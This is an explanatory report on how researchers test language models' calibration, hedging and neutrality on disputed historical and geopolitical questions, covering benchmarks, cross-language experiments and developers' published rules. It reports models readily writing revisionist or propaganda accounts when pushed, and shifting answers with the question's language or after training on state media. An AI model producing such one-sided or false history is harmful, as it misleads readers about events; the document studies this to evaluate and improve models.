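The items in the second column are ones on which the annotators split two to one. One annotator in three is therefore "wrong" by definition, and the annotators themselves averaged 67%. An annotator who felt 90% sure of each of those judgements would have had a calibration error of about 0.23, slightly worse than Claude Haiku's. The column therefore does not prove that models become badly calibrated when experts disagree. Burleigh similarly calls the majority label an imperfect proxy for the truth and the models' uncertainty at least partly appropriate.

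The fall in confidence is more informative than the rise in error. Claude Haiku's confidence dropped by eight percentage points on the items that divided trained annotators, although nobody had told it which items those were. Gemini's confidence hardly changed, and 98% is hard to defend on such items. Burleigh cautions that length or vocabulary might explain the drop, since a long conversation could both lower a model's confidence and confuse a human reader.

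Historians' disputes are probably harder than the cases Burleigh's annotators judged. In each case, the annotators applied one written criterion to one short conversation, and the study included only criteria on which they usually agreed.

### Noticing that a dispute exists

Before comparing percentages, researchers can do a cruder check of whether the model mentions the disagreement at all. A reply that gives one date without qualification leaves the reader to assume the model's confidence is near 100%.

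Fane and Surdeanu ran this check on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a database whose contributors can record conflicting values for the same fact. None of the four models they evaluated acknowledged the disputes reliably, and turning on reasoning mode did more harm than good. A model may spend the extra reasoning steps settling on one value and then report only that value, but the overall result isn't enough to confirm this.

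Pan and colleagues found a similar gap but a different effect of reasoning. They took 1,094 facts on which web sources gave different accounts, confirmed that both accounts also had outside support, and tested 32 models without letting them search. Kimi K3 did best, giving both accounts 52.4% of the time, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at about 50%. All three gave at least one account on more than 97% of questions, so their usual failure was to give one account without mentioning the other.

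In that test, reasoning mode and larger size both improved recall but did not close the gap. The two results are compatible, because a model can remember a second date without telling the user that the date is disputed. Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their web collection supported each account. Models tended to remember a fact when the more common account was widespread, but whether they gave both accounts depended more on how often the rarer one appeared, as one would expect of a system that reproduces its sources.

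Listing both accounts isn't always the best answer. One of Pan and colleagues' examples is Mother Teresa's birthday, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Biographers generally explain that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A reply that presented the two dates as equally credible would have earned full marks, while one that gave only the 26th, which is probably correct, would have counted as incomplete.

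Checks like these need to include some undisputed facts, such as the year the Second World War ended. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling everything disputed.

### Coherence

Some sets of probabilities are wrong whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose a monastery must have been founded on either date A or date B. A tester asks about each date in a separate conversation, and the model gives A 80% and B 60%, which add up to 140% instead of 100%.

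The Brier score shows what is wrong with this. The squared gaps for the two claims add up to 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 if A is right and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 if B is right. Taking 20 points off each probability, which leaves 60% and 40%, lowers the totals to 0.32 and 0.72. Lower is better, so the corrected pair does better in both cases, and the tester has proved that the original answers were faulty without knowing when the monastery was founded. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better under every possible outcome.

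Testers can check other relations in the same way. The chance that a text was written before 1100 cannot exceed the chance that it was written before 1200. A model should also give the same probability when a question is reworded. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, remarks that current AI forecasting systems do understand that probabilities add to 100%. But those systems are set up for forecasting, and an ordinary chatbot answering three separate questions about one monastery may never compare its answers.

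A model can easily be perfectly coherent and still useless. For example, it could give 50% to each of two dates on every question, however the question is worded, or always give 100% to the earlier date.

Xia and colleagues use two kinds of check, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. Confidence should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt or answer changes, and it should change when the meaning of the answer changes. They measure steadiness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores. In their simulation, the program that always gave 50% scored a perfect 1 for steadiness and 0 for sensitivity to a change of answer.

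They then tried ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 real models. Most of the methods gave steady estimates, but those estimates often changed too little when the answer changed. For example, a model might report 80% confidence in date A and, in a fresh conversation that proposed date B, 80% confidence in B. Sensitivity to the answer does not guarantee accuracy, because a model could report very different confidence in the two dates and favour the wrong one every time.

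Comparing models' verdicts is another way to check their confidence without knowing the answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, five leading models each rated 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking service. They used a five-point scale from true to false and stated their confidence in each verdict. When two models give different verdicts on the same claim, at most one can be right. If both are highly confident, at least one has made a confident mistake, though a small one if the verdicts are next to each other on the scale. Agreement shows much less, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

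### Hedging words and repeated answers

Most chatbots express confidence with words like "probably" or "it is possible that" and seldom give a percentage. A researcher can test whether these words are meaningful by asking the same question many times. If a model answers "probably date A" and 18 of 20 further replies are consistent with A, its confidence by this measure is 90%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the confidence of 13 models on 11 sets of questions. A model judge counted how many of the repeated replies contradicted each sentence of the original. The researchers then averaged the resulting confidence for each hedge a model used. They required only that each model use a word like "probably" consistently, even if a human would mean something different by it.

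Models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions but less so across sets. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge differed from the confidence behind individual new sentences by 0.11 on the same set of questions and by 0.26 on different sets. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12. A user who has learned from a model's science answers how much to trust its "probably" may therefore be misled by the same word in its answers about history.

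The models' hedges also differed little from one another. Most models appeared to rank them consistently across different sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often very little from its choice between "likely" and "possibly".

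Readers also add uncertainty, because they attach different probabilities to the same word. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a hedge by a spread of probabilities, which is wider when readers would disagree more about it. They also built a system that rewrites replies with better-fitting hedges, which improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. But the system needs questions with known answers to learn its corrections, so it could not learn them from open historical questions.

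A model's hedges could perfectly match how often it repeats an answer and still not reflect the evidence, because repetition measures only how settled the answer is. A model that has absorbed a popular myth will repeat it 20 times out of 20. In the example of the five books and one chronicle, a model that only reproduced its sources would name date A about 71% of the time. If it also said "probably A", the hedge would match its answers exactly, though the evidence puts A at 33%.

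A model will also look certain about everything if the software always picks the likeliest next word, because its repeated answers will be nearly the same. Aeneas's two date peaks for the *Res Gestae* avoid this problem because the network outputs its whole distribution over dates at once, but they need checking against the truth just as much.

### Forecasting, where the answers do arrive

Nobody knows the answers to questions about next month's events when a model makes its predictions, but the answers are known soon afterwards, so researchers can score thousands of these questions. Models have become very good at them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equal, chance alone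 would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The result also holds only for the best bots, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on it, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the test's developers had published the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville, a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete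 with the best humans, but now thinks they are close.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems rely on prediction markets and will follow every market move, even when the news behind it deserves to be ignored. It also says Metaculus's professionals beat the models by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Wilson's figures no longer support that, since the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026.

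The point about markets has better support. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which sums up what many informed people think. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters on the list in August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Human superforecasters did no better, so this failing isn't unique to AI. These results mean a system could score very well on these questions by copying the price.

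There is no betting market price for the causes of a war or the date of a monastery. The closest substitute is the weight of published opinion, but that opinion may all derive from one chronicle, and nobody loses money if it is wrong.

Forecasters also get regular feedback. The developer of a bot that assigns 90% too often will find out within weeks and can correct it, whereas a model that is overconfident about the medieval church could stay that way indefinitely. Tournament questions also come with precise rules for deciding the answer, and many are of a kind with a known success rate, such as whether a company will meet a deadline. Historians sometimes have similar rates, such as the share of a monastery's early charters that proved to be forgeries, but often they don't.

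Forecasting provides some of the best evidence that models can reach sound probabilities by reasoning, because they can't have read what will happen next month. Some of that skill should be useful in history, because a historian weighing two dates, like a good forecaster, needs to look for reasons to doubt a favoured answer and avoid extreme probabilities without strong grounds.

Researchers could test the transfer by asking models to predict what sealed archives contain. Archives regularly open sealed files on dates announced in advance. Before the opening, a model could give the probability that a particular minister's diary mentions a particular meeting, and researchers could then check the diary. GPT-6.2 Astra did something close to this when it predicted that an unread diary would confirm who drew the 1808 sketchbook. If researchers recorded every prediction, a few hundred would be enough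 to calculate Brier scores on historical questions for a current model, without removing later knowledge from its training. The scores would cover only what documents contain, so a model could score well and still be unreliable on who was to blame.

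## Experiments that change the framing or the language of a question

A researcher can test a model by asking about the same event in several ways, changing only the wording, the assumed viewpoint, the language or the kind of text requested. Suppose a model writes in one reply that China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and in another that it did not. At least one reply is wrong, and the historical evidence cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both. As with incoherent probabilities, the researcher can find the error without knowing the right answer.

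Replies to differently framed questions can differ without conflicting. A museum label and a textbook chapter, for example, will leave out different things. A researcher can check for conflict by translating both replies into the same language and asking whether one person could believe both. If so, the framing changed only the emphasis. The researcher should also repeat each question in exactly the same words, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model contradicts itself between identical requests, its answers will seem to depend on the framing even when they don't.

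### Eleven ways to ask about 500 events

Ortu and colleagues, whose work on historical revisionism includes the Kyshtym example, built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account that follows mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or movement has promoted. Gemma-3-27B, a language model, wrote neutral requests about each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a social media post, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a fact check. A second set of requests pushed for the revisionist account.

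In the factual account of the Sino-Vietnamese War, for example, China launched a large ground offensive into northern Vietnam on 17 February 1979 and fought there until about the middle of March. The revisionist account follows Chinese official statements, which called the operation a successful "self-defensive counterattack" to punish Vietnam for border provocations and for its actions in Cambodia. A neutral request might be for an 80-word museum caption about the war, and a pushing request might be for the same caption from a patriotic Chinese viewpoint.

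Three model judges compare each reply with both accounts and pass or fail it by majority vote. They also score the failed replies from 1 to 4. A caption that presented the counterattack as fact would score 1. One that mentioned "fighting on the border" without saying who invaded would score 2. A caption that treated the two accounts as equally sound would score 3, and one that acknowledged the invasion but included a hedge or a wrong detail would score 4.

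The table gives the share of replies that failed. The last two columns show how differently two of the three judges marked the replies to pushing requests.

| Model | Neutral, majority | Pushing, majority | Pushing, judge GPT-5-nano | Pushing, judge Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% | 71.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
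| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 85.3% |

Under neutral requests, few of the failures were outright falsehoods. Mistral-7B endorsed the revisionist account in 4.2% of its failures, or roughly 1.3% of all its replies, and the other models did so less often. Models much more often softened or left out the worst of an event, as GPT-4.1-mini did in 54.5% of its failures. Grok-3-mini tended towards false balance instead. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures scored 4, which means they acknowledged the central facts. A 14% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 14% of the replies would deceive a reader about what happened.

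Failure rates varied a good deal by format, and were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Some of the difference is due to space, since a 280-character post has to omit more than a textbook chapter does. The failure rates don't measure how often a model contradicted itself. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare a model's museum label with its own fact check and look for claims that cannot both be true.

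### Asking for the false version

The jump to between 80.7% and 96.9% partly measures how readily the models follow instructions, because the pushing requests imitate a user with strong convictions who wants the mainstream account challenged. A model that writes a nationalist speech on request may still give the correct facts when asked plainly, as a human speechwriter could. The result shows that these five models would give a propagandist plenty of help, but not that the pressure changed their account of what happened.

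After the patriotic caption, the researcher could ask in the same conversation, "Who crossed the border first in February 1979?" An answer of "China" would mean that the model had merely complied with the earlier request, while "Vietnam" would mean that the framing had also affected its factual claims.

The judges agreed on the best and worst models only for neutral requests. When requests pushed the models, GPT-5-nano gave GPT-4.1-mini the fewest failures, but Gemma gave Qwen3-32B the fewest and Grok-3-mini the most. Any ranking of the models' resistance is therefore uncertain. The general finding that models usually fail when pushed is more reliable, because every judge failed every model at least 71% of the time.

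To check the judges, five graduate students in language technology marked 30 replies. The judges' majority matched the students' majority about 86% of the time, but with so few replies the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. None of the students was a historian, and no professional historian helped to choose the events or write the accounts, as Ortu and colleagues acknowledge. Some entries contain errors as a result. One is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its own factual account dates the launch to 1968. Guinea supplies 50 of the 500 events, and the models failed on 38% of the neutral requests about it, compared with 11% for Germany. Scarce English-language sources on Guinea may explain much of that gap, but errors in the entries could contribute.

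A historian might also have separated the kinds of question inside an entry. China's invasion of Vietnam is a settled fact, but how far Vietnamese conduct provoked it is a question of cause. A caption giving both governments' reasons could be a good answer to the question of cause. It might still score 3 here for false balance, though it would get a better mark on a test that rewards balance.

Ortu and colleagues tested five models that were small or mid-sized at the time, and none is close to the current frontier, so the neutral failure rates are probably out of date. The dataset is public, so anyone could test a current model on it, preferably with the follow-up question added.

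### Romanian history in four languages

Changing the language is in one way a stricter test than changing the format, because a caption has a reason to be shorter than a chapter, but "yes" should mean the same in Hungarian as in Romanian. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) chose 14 disputed statements with help from a professional medievalist and put them to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Each model answered yes or no, rated its agreement from 1 to 10, and wrote an essay of up to 500 words. A model judge then rated the essay's stance on the same scale.

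The models received every prompt four times with identical wording. They gave the same yes-or-no answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. In the other 19% to 25% of cases, a model contradicted itself without any change in framing. A difference between one Romanian reply and one Hungarian reply is therefore weak evidence that language affects the answer.

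Some differences were too large to be chance. Cocu and colleagues measured how closely the answers in each language matched the consensus across all models and languages. In every language, the models agreed almost completely that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. But the Russian answers matched the consensus at a rate of only 0.15, which would be two models in 13, on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable". The Hungarian answers matched at 0.38 on whether Transylvania's population was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918.

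Answers about the settled event stayed the same while answers about more contestable claims changed, which is reassuring. But the wording of the statements may explain some of the changes. Hungary's own 1910 census recorded Romanian as the mother tongue of a little over half of Transylvania's people. Someone can accept that figure and still doubt that it amounts to "predominantly", and a translator can easily make the word stronger or weaker. The instructions also forbade the answer "It depends". A model that treated the evidence as evenly balanced could show this only by answering yes on some runs and no on others, which would count as instability.

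The changes between formats are harder to excuse, because models often answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low score for agreement in the same language. Gemma-3n and Kimi K2 gave nearly the same answers every time, so Cocu and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that language models are "highly malleable narrative engines". However, the most consistent models were not always judged the most accurate or neutral.

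### Disputed territory in the claimants' languages

Territorial disputes suit this kind of test because each side usually has its own language. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. They asked, for example, in Spanish, Arabic and English whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. GPT-4, then a leading model, named the country in control 76.9% of the time when the question was in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time in rival claimants' languages. They express the effect of language as a relative gap:

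(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 22%.

The gap between a model's answers in different languages would be zero if the language had no effect. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper cut the gap to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34%. Neither instruction should have changed the gap if the model's answers were based on the evidence.

GPT-4's full replies about Crimea appear more consistent across languages than its scores. In Russian, it chose Russia and added that most countries recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia had annexed the peninsula illegally. One person could believe both replies. The multiple-choice question forced the model to choose between the country that controls Crimea and the country most others recognise as its owner, and the language of the question determined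 which it put first.

GPT-4 did worse on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls but most countries recognise as Syrian. When Li and colleagues told it to consider religion and language before choosing, in Hebrew it cited Judaism and the Hebrew language and chose Israel, and in Arabic it cited Islam and the Arabic language and chose Syria. Its reasoning supported whichever conclusion the language suggested, although the population was the same.

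A model's country of origin can matter as well as the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) compared GPT-4 and models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English speakers. They asked each model in all four languages about disputes such as the islets that South Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The answers mostly followed the language of the question on plain facts about a country, but the model's origin had more influence on the disputes. The experiment was small, with 64 disputed questions and mostly models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but its design helps separate the effect of origin from the effect of language. If a Chinese model were tested only in Chinese and backed Chinese claims, a tester could not tell which of the two was responsible.

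### Models that agree more in some languages

The language of a question can also change how readily a model judges any statement true. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made false versions by swapping one item for another. Models then judged each statement true or false in eight languages. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for true statements and for one type of plausible falsehood. As with guessing on HiST-LLM, a model that ignores the facts gains nothing by favouring one answer, because its two percentages still add up to about 100.

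| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.1% | 76.4% | 156.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85.4% | 55.6% | 141.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 29.4% | 117.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 58.0% | 68.6% | 126.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 21.6% | 74.8% | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 75.4% | 86.8% | 162.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 67.2% | 84.8% | 152.0 |

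Llama accepted most of the statements it read in Korean, true or false, so a test with only true statements would wrongly suggest that it knows more in Korean than in English. Qwen rejected most statements in Korean, including true ones, so its high rejection rate there is weak evidence of knowledge. (Its sum is below 100 because Park and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong.) Gemini was much more consistent, but it had also written the statements in all eight languages, which may have helped it.

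These are mostly small models, and Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean, but the warning applies more widely. If a tester asked Llama in Korean whether Dokdo belongs to South Korea, a "yes" might look like national bias when the model might also have said yes to Japan's claim. The same doubt applies to the Romanian statements.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) paired ten pro-Russian statements about the war in Ukraine with ten pro-Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the first statement attributes substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion, and the second attributes it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Chupilkin gave all 20 statements to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages, ten times each, and subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the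 pro-Russian ones. The subtraction cancels out any effect of language that raises a model's agreement with all the statements equally.

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. On a scale where −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian score, they averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Unlike GPT-4 on Crimea in 2023, these fairly recent models did not switch sides when the language changed. The Russian answers also leaned slightly more towards Ukraine than the Mandarin ones, which would be unexpected if the answers in each language simply repeated the line of the corresponding government.

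Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors, negative because lower scores are more pro-Ukrainian). Chupilkin suggests that competing propaganda in the training data may be the cause, but did not trace it. Weak command of a language could also produce some of this pattern, because a model that only partly understands two opposing statements will rate them more alike and score closer to zero. The score closest to zero was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Weak command of the language can't explain the result for Mandarin, however. Translation errors might also contribute, since Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically.

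### From state media to a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues come closest to showing where such differences start. They gathered about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of them.

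Companies seldom disclose their training data, but researchers can infer some of it from a model's output. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly. The models had therefore probably seen this material, but the test doesn't show that it shaped the opinions they express.

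To test how training text affects a model's answers, researchers continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2 13B, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: articles scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of the web. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese replies were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web text answered that it is. The version trained on scripted articles answered that it is not and described China as a democratic country.

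This is strong evidence that such articles can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles could change its answers much more than they would change those of a model trained on a large amount of Chinese.

Because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the state media articles, Waight and colleagues compared models' answers across languages. Nine assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 replies to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, with both replies translated into the same language. They judged the reply to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but chose about evenly on subjects other than China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models also tended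 to answer more favourably about governments in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons alone would be weak evidence, because Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China for reasons of their own, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But the training experiment makes state media a likely cause of at least part of the difference. The researchers report repeating the main comparisons with the newest models available at publication.

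State media's influence is likely to be greatest in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from two large training collections. State media made up no more than about 0.6% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur ones. Those figures include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets supplied a little over half of the Uyghur share. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media supplied 7.7% of pages, all from independent broadcasters.

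Search can bring in the same material when someone asks a question. The 2026 team gave four older models state media articles to read before they answered the questions about disputed territories. When a model read only English-language articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers differed sharply by language, with a relative gap of over 100% for two of the four. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate, as it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia about which country was in control.

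### When answers should differ

Some questions have different right answers for different people. Kim and Kim asked models for "your country's" international dialling code and the first article of its constitution. Korean and Japanese speakers should normally get different replies, because "your country" refers to different places. But language is a poor guide to where someone lives. Many people in Ukraine speak Russian, and a Portuguese speaker may be in Lisbon or São Paulo, so a careful reply includes the name of the country it assumes.

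Differences in sources are often legitimate. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions. Asked who invented the radio, the models mentioned the Russian physicist Alexander Popov 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages. They almost always mentioned Guglielmo Marconi, whatever the language. Across all the disputes, only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact and left out every rival. The Russian and English replies about the radio are compatible and differ mostly in emphasis. The drawback is that someone who asks in English may never hear of Popov.

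*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) found that Wikipedia's language editions tell contested events in Romanian history differently, even though Wikipedia aims at neutrality. It also found that the Russian edition's framing of the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 shifted significantly in 2024. A Hungarian reader asking about Transylvania may well want the Hungarian scholarship. A model can put it first, as long as its reply also covers where other historians disagree and includes the same census figures a Romanian reader would get.

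Developers could remove most of the visible differences between answers in different languages by translating every question into English before the model answers. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence of powerful institutions without removing it. It would also extend any one-sidedness in English sources to answers in every other language. It would be better for the model to weigh sources in several languages, so that it could use a Hungarian census to correct an English textbook, or the reverse.

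When laws conflict, a model should say which country's law it is describing. Under Russian law Crimea is part of Russia, and under Ukrainian law it is part of Ukraine. Both statements are true in every language, and a reply may begin with whichever is more useful to the person asking. For example, a traveller who asks in Russian which border rules apply in Crimea may need different advice in Kyiv than in Moscow. But a reply that leaves out the words "under Russian law" presents one government's claim as fact.

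## Developers' rules on balance and the tests they use

A developer's training and instructions partly determine whether a chatbot mentions Russian law in an answer about Crimea. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, have published rules for controversial subjects and tests of how well their models follow those rules. The United States government has also set conditions for the models it buys.

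### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company wants Claude to behave on its own platforms. Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should be accurate and thorough, choose neutral terms over loaded ones, and treat a range of views with respect. It should make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked, and try to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

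Under that last condition, Claude should give several perspectives on who was to blame for the war in 1914, because historians have no consensus, and on Hiroshima, because the public has no moral consensus. But nobody who knows the evidence doubts that a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym, so the rule gives Claude no reason to present the Soviet government's story as a rival account.

Anthropic uses two main methods to get this behaviour. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that the company rewrote Claude's system prompt to include these guidelines. The other is reinforcement learning that rewards replies for matching written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. That is sensible for a question about tax rates but a poor guide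 when conservatives and liberals dispute a fact. For example, a model should say that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, even though this will sound partisan to some Americans.

These are defaults for Anthropic's own products. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to match their values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so a magazine with a political stance could run a chatbot that reflects it.

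Anthropic's longer document, Claude's constitution, describes the character and values that the company's later training aims for. The version published in January 2026 repeats most of the list above and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. By that standard, the early ChatGPT reply failed because it said only that the ownership of Transnistria was complex and disputed.

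OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two rules that bear directly on controversy, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Under the first, the model describes the significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources. Under the second, it argues for one of them if someone asks. Both are user-level rules, so the user can override them. For example, a student can ask for the strongest case that Germany caused the First World War and get it without a discussion of Serbia's role.

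In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its second, ideological neutrality, forbids slanting answers towards dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. One of the complaints behind the order was about a leading model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

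The first principle is close to what a historian would ask for. A chatbot that gave the population of the Roman Empire as 60 million, with no range, would violate it. The second is harder to apply fairly, because the government buying the model has a large say in what counts as dogma and is a party to many of the controversies people ask about.

Both companies and the government ask for balance or expressed doubt only on questions that lack a consensus, have several significant views, or have conflicting reliable information. A model can follow all of these rules and still mislead the user if it misjudges which questions meet those conditions, for instance by accepting a government's claim that historians are divided over a massacre.

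### Would each side recognise its own view?

Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge reads written answers from a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a socialist might answer questions as if she were a libertarian, and libertarian judges would try to tell her answers from those of real libertarians. If they can't, she understands their position well enough to state it as they would.

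Anthropic's wording sets a slightly easier standard, since Claude only has to describe each side's views in ways that the side "would recognize and support". A researcher could test this for Hiroshima by recruiting 100 people who think the bombing was justified and 100 who think it was not. Each person would read one statement of their own side's case and guess whether it was written by the model or by someone who holds the view. The model would pass if about half the guesses on each side were right, and 40 to 60 correct guesses out of 100 would be consistent with chance. A model that gave revenge for Pearl Harbor as the only defense of the bombing would fail.

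Passing the test would show that the model describes people's beliefs accurately, not that the beliefs are true. A Holocaust denier might recognise his own opinions in a good description of Holocaust denial. This does no harm as long as the description attributes those opinions to deniers and also includes what happened.

It also matters who speaks for each side. A military historian who defends the bombing with casualty estimates may not recognise the reasons of a veteran who was waiting to invade Japan, even though both defend it. A tester would have to decide which of them the model should imitate.

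### Anthropic's paired prompts

The test Anthropic released in November 2025 is easier to run because it doesn't need supporters of either side to read anything. It uses pairs of prompts that make requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out to one pair per combination. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story, and others ask the model to evaluate evidence or say what it would support.

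Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the replies on three measures. The first is even-handedness, which requires both replies in a pair to be helpful and to have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second, opposing perspectives, is based on the caveats, counterarguments and expressions of uncertainty within a reply. The third counts refusals.

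The models that Anthropic tested have all since been replaced, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The settings also differed.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | None |

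Anthropic treats the top four models as about level. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 calls for caution because Claude was instructed to be even-handed and GPT-5 was not, and Anthropic found that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference. Gemini came first without one, however, so a model doesn't need such instructions to do well.

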